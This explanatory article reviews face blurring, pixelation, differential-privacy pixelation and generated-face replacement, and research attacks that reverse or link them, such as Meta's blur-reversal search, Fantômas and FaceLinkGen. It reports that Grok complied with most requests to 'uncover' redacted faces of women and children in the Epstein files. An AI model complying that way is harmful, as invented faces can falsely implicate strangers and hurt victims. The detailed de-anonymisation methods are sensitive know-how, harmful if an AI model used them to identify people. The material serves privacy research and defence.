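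The second incident followed the US Justice Department's release on 30 January of more than three million pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department had placed black boxes over faces in many photographs because the law required it to remove information that could identify victims. X users asked Grok to uncover the faces of women and children. The investigative group Bellingcat found 31 such requests between 30 January and 5 February, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026) records that Grok generated images in response to 27 of them. One request had more than 17.6 million views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

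Landymore's *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files*, reporting on Bellingcat's investigation, says some of Grok's results were believable and others "comically bad". After Bellingcat contacted X, Grok ignored 14 of 16 further requests. In CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026), Bellingcat's research director, Giancarlo Fiorella, explains that Grok "has no way of knowing what's actually hidden" and guesses from the rest of the picture.

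A realistic invented face is likely to resemble somebody unconnected to the photograph, and viewers who take it for a restored photograph may accuse that person or present them as a victim of abuse. DW adds that the fabrications create false leads and may hurt the real victims again. The release itself also put victims at risk, because a missing redaction box exposes someone even if nobody uses AI. Over a dozen survivors complained that the department had hidden identities inconsistently.

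### Why a box leaves nothing to restore

Let $x$ be the published picture and $y$ a possible hidden face. The probability that $y$ is the right face depends on two things:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The term $p(y)$ is how common a face like $y$ is, and $p(x\mid y)$ is how likely that face is to produce the published picture $x$. Most faces would look different from $x$ once blurred, so their $p(x\mid y)$ is low and an attacker can rule them out.

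A black box over a face looks the same whoever is underneath, so the term $p(x\mid y)$ is the same for every face and the covered area rules out nobody. An image generator can still use what remains visible, such as hair, skin tone and build, to draw a face that plausibly matches. A better generator would draw a more realistic face, but it would have no more information about which face is correct.

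Anyone can check a restored face by blurring it again with the same setting and comparing the result with the published picture. A mismatch shows that the restoration is wrong, but a match doesn't prove it right, because other faces could blur to the same result. The check is useless when a black box covers the face, since every invented face would pass.

Revelio's portraits are partly invented too. Heavy blur removes the detail of the eyelids and lip edges, so the model has to fill it in from other photographs of the target or of people who look similar. This is why its 50 attempts at one face can give different results. The vote among them works because the blurred picture still makes the right person the most likely result.

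### How far the invented faces were from the real ones

To measure how accurately chatbots reconstruct faces, Cooper and Farid removed the lower half of 400 portraits and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete all of the faces and Grok to complete 80. They scored each completed face against the original using cosine similarity. For comparison, two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people of the same apparent race and gender scored 0.04. Gemini's faces averaged 0.52, Grok's 0.51 and ChatGPT's 0.34.

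On this scale, Revelio's restorations of heavily blurred faces would score about 0.65 (the cosine of 0.86 radians) for people who were not in its database. The chatbots did worse, even though the upper half of each face was visible.

A second test used photographs of 91 US senators wearing medical masks. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks and fill in the faces, then compared the results with official portraits. At a threshold that would falsely match one in every 100 pairs of different people, 8.1% of the reconstructed faces failed to match the senators' own portraits. At a threshold that allowed only one false match in a million, 52.3% failed, compared with about 0.005% for ordinary photographs of the same person. A search through ten million people at the stricter threshold would therefore produce about ten wrong matches and miss the right person roughly half the time.

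The chatbots were also inconsistent. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. An investigator who saw only one of those faces could not tell whether it was among the better ones.

These results support the conclusion that AI unmasking is unsuitable for identifying people, but they do not mean that a mask makes someone anonymous. Nearly half the AI-unmasked senators still matched at the strictest threshold. Much of that success may come from the eyes and forehead, which the mask left visible, and some from the chatbots' training on famous faces. Cooper and Farid did not report how well the masked photographs would have matched without any AI completion, so it is unclear whether the invented half of the face helped or hurt. They note that specialised systems can match masked faces directly against a database of known people.

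A box over only the eyes barely hindered recognition in the 2005 tests by Newton, Sweeney and Malin. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend covering the full face.

### Whether blurring is finished

"Blurring, as we have known it, is over," anlen and Ivens (2026) wrote in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* They work for WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, and Human Rights Watch. Their organisations publish pictures of people who could face arrest or violence if recognised. In training sessions, anlen and Ivens used to mock television detectives who sharpen a blurry face with a few clicks, but they now think the detectives were partly right.

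They ran a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial sharpening tools, which produced plausible faces. They do not claim that these were the children's real faces, but argue that even an inaccurate result can suggest age, gender and ethnicity and so narrow the search.

Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP (2026) in January that AI enhancement "tends to hallucinate details". He was discussing another picture, which someone had made by sharpening a real video frame. The general restoration tools in the Revelio tests had the same problem with blurred faces. Under heavy blur, GFP-GAN and DifFace produced sharp portraits, but a recogniser could link only 1% of them to the right person. A clear face from a commercial sharpening tool is therefore poor evidence that the tool has recovered the real one.

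The warning from anlen and Ivens is mainly for people who publish pictures, since an attacker with the right photographs and a purpose-built model can identify many blurred faces. Farid's is mainly for people who believe "enhanced" pictures. They conflict over the Minneapolis case, which anlen and Ivens describe as AI turning an unidentifiable photograph into one that people could check against databases. Farid's account is better, because the agent's lower face was behind a mask and Grok had no hidden features to recover. A database search with the invented face could just as easily have pointed to a stranger. The best evidence that blurring is unsafe comes instead from Revelio and the earlier matching experiments, which used large portraits and labelled photographs.

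The most common recommendation from the experts anlen and Ivens consulted was to cover anything that could identify a person, including tattoos and number plates, with solid blocks of colour. They accept that this works but worry that it could harm human-rights reporting, because a blurred face still gives viewers a sense of a human being and a black square may not. A second suggestion was to put a generated face over the real one and then blur it, so that reversing the blur would reveal a fabricated person. When anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, reversing the blur produced an older man who seemed to be screaming. But the generated face might resemble a real stranger, and critics could accuse an organisation of tampering with evidence.

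The third suggestion was to combine several treatments, such as blurring, shrinking, heavy compression and random noise. The Revelio results give this only limited support, because compression defeated the attack completely until the researchers trained the attack to handle it, after which it recovered most of its accuracy. Combined treatments will stop someone with a ready-made tool more reliably than someone who can copy the whole procedure. Shrinking differs because it permanently discards detail, which protects the person if too little remains to tell the likely candidates apart.

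Human Rights Watch had already stopped relying on darkness or later blurring in 2024 when filming people who need anonymity. Its teams now film them facing away from the camera or behind an object, or film only their shadows, and keep recognisable landmarks out of the shot. This also avoids creating a clear original that someone could steal or leak, though a person's build, clothes and way of moving may still identify them. Blurred pictures that organisations have already published are harder to protect, because anyone may have kept a copy to attack later with a better model.

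## Meta's comparison of blurring, pixelation and blacking out in image datasets

Companies and universities publish large collections of photographs for training vision models, and many show bystanders. Publishers who want to protect these people usually run a face detector and blur whatever it finds. In December 2025, Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR compared blurring with three alternatives. They tested how well each treatment hides information and how much accuracy a vision model loses when trained on the treated pictures.

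The alternatives are pixelation, pixelation with added random noise (DP-Pix), and a black box over the face, which the paper calls "cropping" although it cuts nothing off the picture. The pixelation settings give the number of blocks across the face, not the width of each block. A 4 × 4 setting covers the face with sixteen blocks, and a 1 × 1 setting turns it into a single patch of its average colour.

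Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that blur is the least private of the four methods and that pixelation and DP-Pix offer both privacy and usefulness. Their evidence against blur is strong, but their case for pixelation holds only at very coarse settings.

### Searching for a picture that blurs to the same result

Blurring a restored face again can expose a wrong restoration, and the Meta attack turns this check into a search. It starts with random noise, blurs it with the publisher's own code and measures the difference from the published picture. It then adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this 5,000 times. If $y$ is the published picture and $G$ is the blurring code with settings $p$, the attack looks for

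$$x^*=\arg\min_x \|y-G(x,p)\|$$

Unlike Revelio, it needs no training on photographs of faces.

A two-pixel example shows why the search can succeed. Suppose each blurred pixel is three quarters its original value plus one quarter its neighbour's, and the published values are 60 and 80. Only original values of 50 and 90 would produce them.

Rounding makes the search harder in two ways. First, it destroys information, especially under heavy blur. If the weights in the example were 0.51 and 0.49, blurring would shrink the difference between the values to a fiftieth of its original size, and restoring it would turn a rounding error of one brightness level into an error of 50 levels.

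The second problem is that the search relies on slopes, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. A rounded output stays the same until the input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Mahloujifar and colleagues kept the rounding in their copy of the code but set the software to treat its slope as 1.

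The researchers also had to copy the shortcuts used in image libraries. PIL, a common Python library, approximates a Gaussian blur with three averaging passes along the rows and three along the columns, rounding after each pass. The OpenCV function they attacked gives every pixel in the window the same weight. Both libraries extend the picture beyond its edges by reflecting it. The researchers rebuilt all these steps in PyTorch, a machine-learning library that can calculate the slopes.

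The attacker in this test knows the exact code, its settings and which part of the picture it altered. This assumption favours the attacker, but it isolates the weakness of the blur itself, and some publishers release their code with the data.

### What the attacks recovered

Mahloujifar and colleagues restored some blurred faces as examples, but did not test whether anyone could recognise them, to avoid violating real people's privacy. They measured success on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and 400 number plates. For the digits and house numbers, the lighter blur had a radius of one tenth of the picture's diagonal, and the heavier blur one seventh. The lighter setting matches the one earlier researchers used to blur faces in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

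In a second attack, called discrimination in the paper, the researchers acted as adapted attackers by training a digit reader on obscured digits. The table gives the percentage of digits each reader got right. The "as published" and "after reversal" columns use a reader trained on clear digits, which scored 94.5% on clear house numbers and 98.8% on clear handwriting.

| Treatment | House numbers, as published | After reversal | Adapted reader | Handwriting, as published | After reversal | Adapted reader |
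|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 56.8 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 47.8 | 79.8 | 97.6 |
| Heavier blur | 29.6 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 12.9 | 58.8 | 95.8 |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 55.1 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 83.5 |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 51.2 |
| Pixelation, 1 × 1 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 80.9 |

Reversing the blur recovered much of the lost accuracy. At the ImageNet blur setting, it raised accuracy on house numbers from 57% to 84%, ten points below the score on clear pictures. On number plates, which had a much lighter blur for their size, it raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88%.

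Reversal achieved nothing against pixelation. It searches for a picture that, once pixelated, matches the published one. Pixelating the published picture again leaves it unchanged, so that picture is already a perfect match, as are countless others.

The adapted reader did much better, as in the 2016 experiment. At 4 × 4, it got 84% of the handwritten digits right, compared with 23% for the ordinary reader after reversal. Even at 1 × 1, where each digit is a single shade of grey, it got 22% right, because some digits use more ink than others. Always naming the most common digit would get about half that.

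House numbers are messier and harder to read. Roughly a fifth of the digits are 1s, so a score near 20% is little better than always guessing 1. By that standard, 2 × 2 pixelation hid the house numbers well, but 4 × 4 pixelation did not.

### The guarantee behind DP-Pix

The noise in DP-Pix is meant to defeat attackers however good their models are. Liyue Fan, then at the University at Albany, introduced the method in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about a particular piece of the data behind it. Fan applied it to pairs of pictures, $I_1$ and $I_2$, that differ in at most $m$ pixels. For any possible output $O$, the randomised treatment $A$ must satisfy

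$$\Pr[A(I_1)=O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(I_2)=O]$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, no output is more than about 1.1 times as likely from one picture as from the other, so the output is little help in working out which one the publisher started with. When $\epsilon$ is 1, the ratio can reach 2.7.

To meet the limit, the publisher averages each block of $b \times b$ pixels and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale is

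$$\frac{255\,m}{b^2\,\epsilon}$$

Changing $m$ pixels can shift the block averages by a total of at most $255m/b^2$, and the noise must be large enough to hide that shift. Bigger blocks need less noise because each pixel counts for less in the average.

Fan tested the method on the same 40 people as the 2016 experiment, with 16-pixel blocks, $m$ set to 16 and an attacker who trained on noisy portraits. The noise scales in the table are calculated from the formula.

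| $\epsilon$ | Noise scale, in brightness levels out of 255 | Portraits identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 96.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 43.8 |
| 0.3 | 53 | 18.8 |
| 0.1 | 159 | 3.8 |

Guessing would identify 2.5%, so the strongest noise protected people almost completely. But the guarantee means only that an attacker cannot tell which of two versions of a portrait, differing in 16 of its 10,304 pixels, is the original. Portraits of two different people differ in thousands of pixels, so the guarantee does not cover a person's identity. At $\epsilon = 1$ the guarantee held in full, and the model still identified 62 of the 80 test portraits correctly.

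Fan notes that publishers can choose a larger $m$. The strip around the eyes takes up about 120 pixels, and setting $m$ to cover it would require a noise scale of 239 at $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is nearly the whole range from black to white.

A later version, Fan's *Differential Privacy for Image Publication* (2019), adds DP-Blur, which applies DP-Pix with 4-pixel blocks and then blurs the result. The adapted attacker identified 88.8% of portraits with ordinary blurring and 17.5% with DP-Blur at $\epsilon = 1$. Most of that improvement probably comes from heavier noise, because the smaller blocks raise the noise scale from 16 to 255.

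Video quickly weakens the protection. If software adds fresh noise to every frame, an attacker can cancel much of it by averaging the frames. Averaging 100 frames of a still face makes the noise ten times smaller. Fan suggests obscuring the face in only the first frame and pasting the result into the rest, which would also hide changes of expression.

Mahloujifar and colleagues use Gaussian noise and a different guarantee. They treat each person as the full range of photographs that a camera could take of them, and ask how much two people's ranges overlap after treatment. Their measure, the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$, is zero when the ranges are identical and grows as they separate. A blur without rounding leaves it unchanged, a black box reduces it to zero, and pixelation may lower it but cannot raise it. For DP-Pix they prove that

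$$D_\alpha\big(M(P_k),M(P_l)\big)\le\frac{\alpha\,W_2(P_k,P_l)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $P_k$ and $P_l$ are the two people's photographs, $M$ is the treatment and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. $W_2$ is how far one person's photographs would have to change to become the other's, and $\alpha$ controls how much weight the measure gives to outputs that are much more likely for one person than for the other.

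The formula guarantees little at the chosen noise level, 0.04. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual in such code, that is about 10 levels out of 255, less than half the weakest noise in Fan's tests. If two grey portraits differ by a tenth of the brightness range in each of their sixteen blocks, the squared distance between them is 16 × 0.1², or 0.16, and dividing by 0.04² gives a limit of 100 times $\alpha$. The distance between the portraits is ten times the noise level, so an attacker who had both originals would almost never confuse them. The noise also gave little protection in the digit tests, where it lowered the adapted reader's score on 4 × 4 handwriting only from 83.5% to 80.9%.

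### The recommended settings

The researchers released their methods and suggested settings as a software package, also called Privacy Blur. For faces, their own training tests used 1 × 1 pixelation and 4 × 4 DP-Pix with noise of 0.04, two settings that offer very different protection.

A face pixelated to 1 × 1 is a single flat colour, which few people would call pixelation. A viewer might get some idea of skin tone and lighting from its three colour values but could hardly identify anyone from them, so this is nearly as safe as blacking out the face.

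DP-Pix at 4 × 4 keeps sixteen blocks, and Mahloujifar and colleagues did not test it against face recognition. Hao and colleagues' adapted model still identified more than a third of faces reduced to nine distinct values. Adding light noise to sixteen blocks is unlikely to protect faces much better, so publishers should not rely on this setting for people who need anonymity.

A 2024 test on real faces by Stenger and colleagues also favours covering the face completely. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) reports that a solid mask gave the strongest privacy in the test, which also included several blurs, pixelation and generated faces.

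Even blacking out protects only the faces that the software finds, and Meta assumed a good detector in its tests. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) checked Amazon's face detector by hand on 20 kinds of picture that they expected to be difficult. The detector missed about two faces in every 50 pictures, or about one after paid workers corrected its results.

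The Meta tests also leave out everything around the face. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer with a blacked-out face, whom a viewer could identify from the team shirt and number. Blurring faces barely reduces the accuracy of software that matches people across cameras by their whole appearance, according to *How important are faces for person re-identification?*.

### What obscured faces cost a vision model

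To measure utility, Mahloujifar and colleagues obscured the faces in several training sets and trained a new model on each version. They trained ImageNet models to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained MetaCLIP models on 2.1 billion captioned pictures, then tested them on tasks such as naming traffic signs. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, to train some models to outline objects and others to map the surface of people's bodies. The first three columns give percentages of correct answers, and the last two give average precision, a score out of 100 for how accurately the model locates things.

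| Treatment | ImageNet | MetaCLIP on ImageNet | MetaCLIP on traffic signs | Object outlines | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.0 | 64.4 | 39.0 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Pixelation, 1 × 1 | 75.4 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.1 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 34.4 | 61.0 |

These figures mostly don't show the steady trade-off that Mahloujifar and colleagues describe, in which blur is the most accurate and the black box the least. Blur has the lowest score on ImageNet, and it clearly beats the other obscured versions only on body pose and traffic signs. The traffic-sign result is probably luck, because blur also beat the untouched pictures there, and blurring faces should not make a model better at reading signs. The researchers give one figure per treatment with no measure of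 chance variation, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

Obscuring faces therefore reduces model performance only slightly, and the choice of treatment makes little difference. Replacing blur with a black box lowered the pose score by 0.7 points and made almost no difference to ImageNet accuracy or to how well models outlined objects. The main argument against using black boxes in these training sets is that they look unpleasant.

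The ImageNet result matches earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who trained 15 kinds of network three times each on images with clear, blurred and covered faces. On average, blurring faces lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and covering them with grey lowered it by 0.9. They also fine-tuned the networks on four other tasks, including spotting smiles and glasses in portraits, and found no consistent loss of accuracy from obscuring faces.

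A small average loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because only three of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people and only 17% of the pictures contain a face. The loss was larger for objects that people hold or wear near the face. When Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses, blurring lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks.

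Obscuring faces can harm training much more when people are prominent in the pictures. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained a model to locate people's joints and facial points in COCO and tested it on unaltered photographs. It scored 65.2 when trained on the original images, 53.5 when trained on blurred faces and 52.0 when trained on faces covered in grey. Obscuring faces made no significant difference on two sets of street scenes filmed from cars, where people mostly appear small.

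They think the model probably learned to treat a blur or a grey patch as a sign of a person, and then did worse on ordinary photographs because they lacked that sign. The model also became worse at finding whole people, so the missing facial points cannot explain all of the loss. Obscured faces can also cause errors in a model that has already been trained. In *Evaluation of the Square Eyes Model as a Screening Tool* (2026), screen-detection software used on pictures from children's wearable cameras sometimes mistook a square-edged face blur for a device.

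Mahloujifar and colleagues also used COCO, but their body pose scores fell by only about two points. The soft edges of their blur may be harder for a model to learn as a sign of a person, but their flat patches and black boxes had hard edges and lowered scores only a little more. The tasks differed too, since mapping the surface of a body depends less on the face than locating the eyes and nose does. The test pictures may also have differed, because the Meta paper specifies untouched test pictures only for MetaCLIP. A model that saw the same patches in training and testing would lose less accuracy.

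Publishers could avoid this problem by training on the original pictures and obscuring only what they release or store. Chen and colleagues tried this with software that finds similar documents for German police, and the model trained on originals gave the results closest to those from before anonymisation. But those earlier results, which they treated as the correct answers, came from the same model, and this favoured it. Privacy law may also prevent a developer from keeping the originals.

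Hiding clothing and build along with the face reduces a trained model's accuracy far more than hiding the face alone. When Hukkelås and Lindseth blurred whole bodies in the COCO training pictures, the score for locating joints and facial points fell from 65.2 to 4.4. When they replaced the bodies with solid grey silhouettes, it fell to 2.0.

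## Replacing faces with generated ones

Blurred or covered faces don't look like anything in ordinary photographs, which can distort what models learn when they are trained on them. Substitute faces avoid this problem, and some also keep the expression or direction of gaze that researchers want to study. Software can make a substitute by averaging several people's faces, generating a new face, or changing only the features that identify the person. Some tools instead alter the real face so slightly that people still recognise it but recognition software does not, and others replace the whole body. How well each method resists an attacker who has adapted to it depends largely on how much of the real face remains in the output.

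### Averaging similar faces

Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, introduced k-same, the method behind most face averaging. The software picks a face from a collection, finds the $k-1$ faces most like it, and averages all $k$ of them pixel by pixel:

$$\bar I=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_j$$

It publishes this average in place of each of the $k$ originals, then removes those originals from the collection and repeats with the rest.

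If $k$ is 10, ten people share one published face, and no recogniser can tell the ten identical pictures apart. Whether it gives all ten the same name or guesses at random among the ten people, it is right at most one time in ten on average. So no recogniser can be right more than $1/k$ of the time. In tests on 805 portraits, with $k$ between 2 and 100, accuracy stayed below this limit even when the attacker had trained on averaged faces.

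The proof requires each person to appear only once in the collection. In *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, Gross and Sweeney deliberately broke this condition by using pictures of 203 people with three expressions each, and recognition rose far above $1/k$. The closest match to a photograph is often another photograph of the same person, so an average of three faces may contain only one person. Video also breaks the condition, since every frame is another picture of the same face.

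The collection must also be complete before averaging starts, and the limit applies only to the face. Newton and colleagues add that an attacker might identify all $k$ people whose faces were averaged and act against them as a group.

Newer software often drops the conditions and so loses the guarantee. By default, the k-same tool in *FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei et al., 2026) averages ten similar faces from a separate reference set. It can therefore process pictures one at a time, but it doesn't ensure that ten real people end up with the same published face. The tool may also choose many of the same reference faces for two photographs of one person, producing similar averages that an adapted attacker could learn to match.

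Averaging faces tends to smooth away expressions and leaves faint double edges where the faces do not line up. A variant called k-Same-Select averages only faces that share a label, such as "smiling", and Gross and Sweeney report that it preserves expressions better. It would not preserve gaze unless the pictures were also labelled for gaze.

### Filling the gap with a new face

DeepPrivacy deletes the whole face and generates another in its place. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, one to generate faces and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator receives only the surrounding picture and a few points marking the pose, so it cannot copy the deleted pixels and must generate the expression and gaze too. The result is useful for detecting or counting people, but not for studying how a patient's face moves during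 an interview.

CIAGAN, by Maximov, Elezi and Leal-Taixé (2020), also generates a new face, and gives the user more control over it. The generator receives an identity label and landmark points from the real face, and changing the label produces a different face. The landmarks can preserve the pose and some of the expression, but they can also preserve some of the person's identity, as they probably did in the UP-GAN faces.

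### Changing only the identity

A third family tries to separate who a person is from how they look at that moment. Wen, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IdentityDP*, trained a network to split a face into an identity embedding and a set of attributes, such as pose and expression. The software adds random noise to the embedding and rebuilds the face from the noisy embedding and the original attributes. The scale of the noise is

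$$\frac{\Delta f}{\epsilon}$$

where $\Delta f$ is the largest possible difference between two people's embeddings and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee, as in DP-Pix.

This guarantee is more relevant than the one for DP-Pix because it applies to any two people's identity embeddings rather than to two portraits that differ in a few pixels. But it does not cover the attributes, which pass through without noise, so an attacker can still use any identity information the network has left in them, for instance in the shape of the jaw. These methods are most useful to researchers who need realistic faces with natural expressions, but they depend on cleanly separating identity from attributes, which nobody has proved possible.

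### Misleading the recogniser

The last family of methods leaves the face almost unchanged, including gaze and expression, because it is meant for people who want friends to recognise them online. Tools such as TIP-IM add small changes to a photograph, calculated to give it a misleading embedding. Fawkes makes similar changes to photographs that a company might collect to train a recogniser, so that the recogniser later fails on unaltered photographs of the same person.

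Wen and colleagues object that such changes work reliably only against the recognisers they target. An attacker can also train a new recogniser on the altered pictures, and the changes were not designed to fool that recogniser.

### Fantômas: which of 15 methods could be reversed

Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (*Fantômas*, 2024) tried to reverse 15 anonymisation methods with a single type of neural network. They trained it on pairs of clear and anonymised photographs of 4,500 celebrities, then used it to restore anonymised pictures of 300 others. Ordinary face recognition systems compared the results with clear photographs of those 300 people, so a random guess would be right 0.33% of the time.

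Most image networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they can sharpen a blurred picture but not reassemble a shuffled one. Todt and colleagues added a layer in which any part of the output can depend on any part of the input. Unlike the restoration network that Hao and colleagues used, theirs could therefore learn to move blocks of pixels back to their original places.

Eleven of the 15 treatments proved at least partly reversible:

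- **Shuffled pixels or blocks:** recognition returned almost to the level for clear photographs, because shuffling removes no information.
- **Blur, pixelation and random noise:** the network recovered part of the face from what remained. It almost completely reversed DP Snow, which turns a share of the pixels grey and carries a formal privacy guarantee.
- **A bar over the eyes:** the rest of the face was enough to identify people. Recognisers trained on masked faces did better than the restoration, probably because wrongly reconstructed eyes are worse than none.
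- **Fawkes:** the network largely removed its small changes.

Of the 15 treatments, the four that resisted reversal were DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and two versions of k-same. After attempted reversal, recognisers identified at most 15% of the faces treated with any of these four. The average for three of the recognisers across all 15 treatments was 49%.

Todt and colleagues attribute the difference to what each treatment does with the identifying information. A blur averages neighbouring pixels of one face, so every value in the result still comes from that person. A bar leaves most of the face untouched. DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN overwrite the face with invented features, and k-same overwrites most of it with features from other people.

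The version of k-same in this test averaged each portrait with the most similar faces from a background set of 200 people, so it had no $1/k$ guarantee. The result was measured against an attacker who did not have this set. Someone who obtained it and worked out which nine faces had gone into an average of ten could recover the original portrait by multiplying the average by ten and subtracting those nine faces. Rounding would leave an error of at most five brightness levels per pixel.

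Faces anonymised by an "irreversible" method can still be recognisable. A 15% success rate would be 45 times the rate for guessing, and adapted recognisers did better than reversal against DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and one version of k-same. A hard-to-reverse method could still produce natural-looking faces, but only DeepPrivacy scored above average for naturalness when 450 people rated the results.

### FaceLinkGen: recognising faces that only people were meant to recognise

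In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked four tools designed to stop software from recognising a face while keeping it recognisable to people. TIP-IM and Protego add small changes, WDP makes its changes with a diffusion model, and PerceptFace generates a similar-looking face with a different embedding. The researchers did not test tools such as DeepPrivacy, which are not designed to keep the person recognisable.

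Their attack uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. It starts with two copies of the same face recogniser. The "teacher" never changes and receives clear photographs. The "student" receives protected versions, and training adjusts it until its embeddings match the teacher's. For two photographs $x_0$ and $x_1$ of one person, training minimises

$$1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{1}\sum_{j=0}^{1}\cos\big(s(P(x_i)),\,t(x_j)\big)$$

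where $P$ is the protection tool, $s$ the student and $t$ the teacher. Each protected photograph has to match both clear ones. If it had to match only its own original, the student could succeed by learning the lighting or the angle of the head. A second, smaller term keeps the student accurate on ordinary photographs, because an attacker who searches the internet will find both kinds.

The attacker must be able to run the protection tool but doesn't need to know how it works. Guo and colleagues trained the student on 2,048 photographs of 1,024 people. They then searched for 192 other people in a gallery of 107,676 photographs, which contained one matching picture of each person and 107,484 unprotected pictures of others. The table gives rank-1 accuracy, which they call recall, as a percentage. Only one of the two matching pictures, either the search picture or the one in the gallery, was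 protected in the first three columns, and both were protected in the last two.

| Tool | One protected: ordinary recogniser | One protected: restored first | One protected: FaceLinkGen | Both protected: ordinary recogniser | Both protected: FaceLinkGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1 | 96.9 | 89.6 | 25.5 | 88.5 |
| WDP | 0.5 | 3.1 | 48.4 | 68.2 | 62.0 |
| PerceptFace | 3.6 | 25.5 | 82.3 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
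| Protego | 2.6 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 2.6 | 91.1 |

With one picture protected, all four tools looked effective against an ordinary recogniser but failed against the adapted one. Even with WDP, the best of the four, FaceLinkGen still found about half the people. The gallery was much larger than in most earlier face experiments, so the result does not depend on a short list of candidates. However, the test required the right person to be in the gallery, and the photographs came from a celebrity collection.

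Restoring the original picture worked better than FaceLinkGen against TIP-IM but almost completely failed against WDP. A developer who tested WDP only with restoration would have concluded that it was safe.

Some login systems send a server a scrambled face, which software can match but people cannot recognise. The developers of one such system, MinusFace, had reported that it resisted restoration. Guo and colleagues tested it by training a network to restore the faces. Amazon's face-matching service accepted none of the restored faces as the right person when the researchers used the original training method, but 99.8% when they used a better one.

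Another system, DecoyFace, hides a second person's face in the data so that restoration networks recover that face instead of the real one. This worked against restoration, but FaceLinkGen recovered the real person's embedding and used it to generate a new portrait. Amazon's face recognition matched 75% of these portraits to the photograph that DecoyFace had scrambled, and 42% to a different photograph of the same person. The 42% figure is a better guide to how often an attacker could use the portrait to find someone.

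### Linking recordings without a name

Without any special attack, an ordinary recogniser matched two pictures of the same person 91.7% of the time when PerceptFace had protected both. PerceptFace changes a given face in much the same way each time, so both pictures receive similar substitutes. Guo and colleagues compare this to a device that hides its network address behind a false one that never changes.

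Suppose the hospital films its patient in March and again in June, and the software gives her the same substitute face both times. A viewer can tell that the recordings show the same person without knowing who she is. If she mentions her street in one and her employer in the other, the viewer can combine the two clues. Anyone who identifies her in one recording can also identify her in the other.

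The 91.7% figure probably overstates how easily this would work in a research archive. PerceptFace's output differs enough from ordinary photographs that its embeddings form a separate cluster. The gallery contained only 192 protected pictures, so the search was effectively limited to those. In an archive where every face has gone through the same software, a protected picture would not stand out. Protego's pictures did not cluster, and the ordinary recogniser matched only 2.6% of them.

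Giving a person a new, randomly chosen face in each recording would prevent the generated face from linking the recordings, but would also stop researchers from following a patient over time. The hospital could keep a private list of which recordings belong together and share it only with researchers who need it. Within one video, keeping the same generated face reveals little, since viewers can usually tell that it is the same person anyway. Some methods do this deliberately. *Face Deidentification with Generative Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes k-diff-furthest, a relative of k-same that keeps the substitute faces distinct so that software can track people through a video. Designers of voice maskers must also choose whether to give a person the same pseudo-speaker in every recording or a new one each time.

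### Altered pictures that make the software leak

Many face replacers use a recogniser to make sure that the substitute differs enough from the real person. In September 2026, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* that this creates another weakness. They attacked FIVA, which computes the embedding of the real face, picks a fake embedding at a set distance from it and generates a face to match. If somebody alters the input so that the recogniser computes the wrong embedding, FIVA measures the distance from that wrong embedding, and the new face may resemble the real one.

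The researchers altered faces with calculated noise and with distortions that imitate snow or fog, then checked whether FIVA's output still matched the person. They used a threshold at which a recogniser falsely matches one pair of strangers in 1,000. Without alteration, 0.2% of the outputs matched. The share rose to 20% when the attacker calculated the changes with FIVA's own recogniser, ArcFace. It was about 9% with a similar recogniser, ElasticFace, and under 2% with less similar ones. At a stricter threshold of one false match in 100,000, the figures for ArcFace and ElasticFace fell to 7% and 2%.

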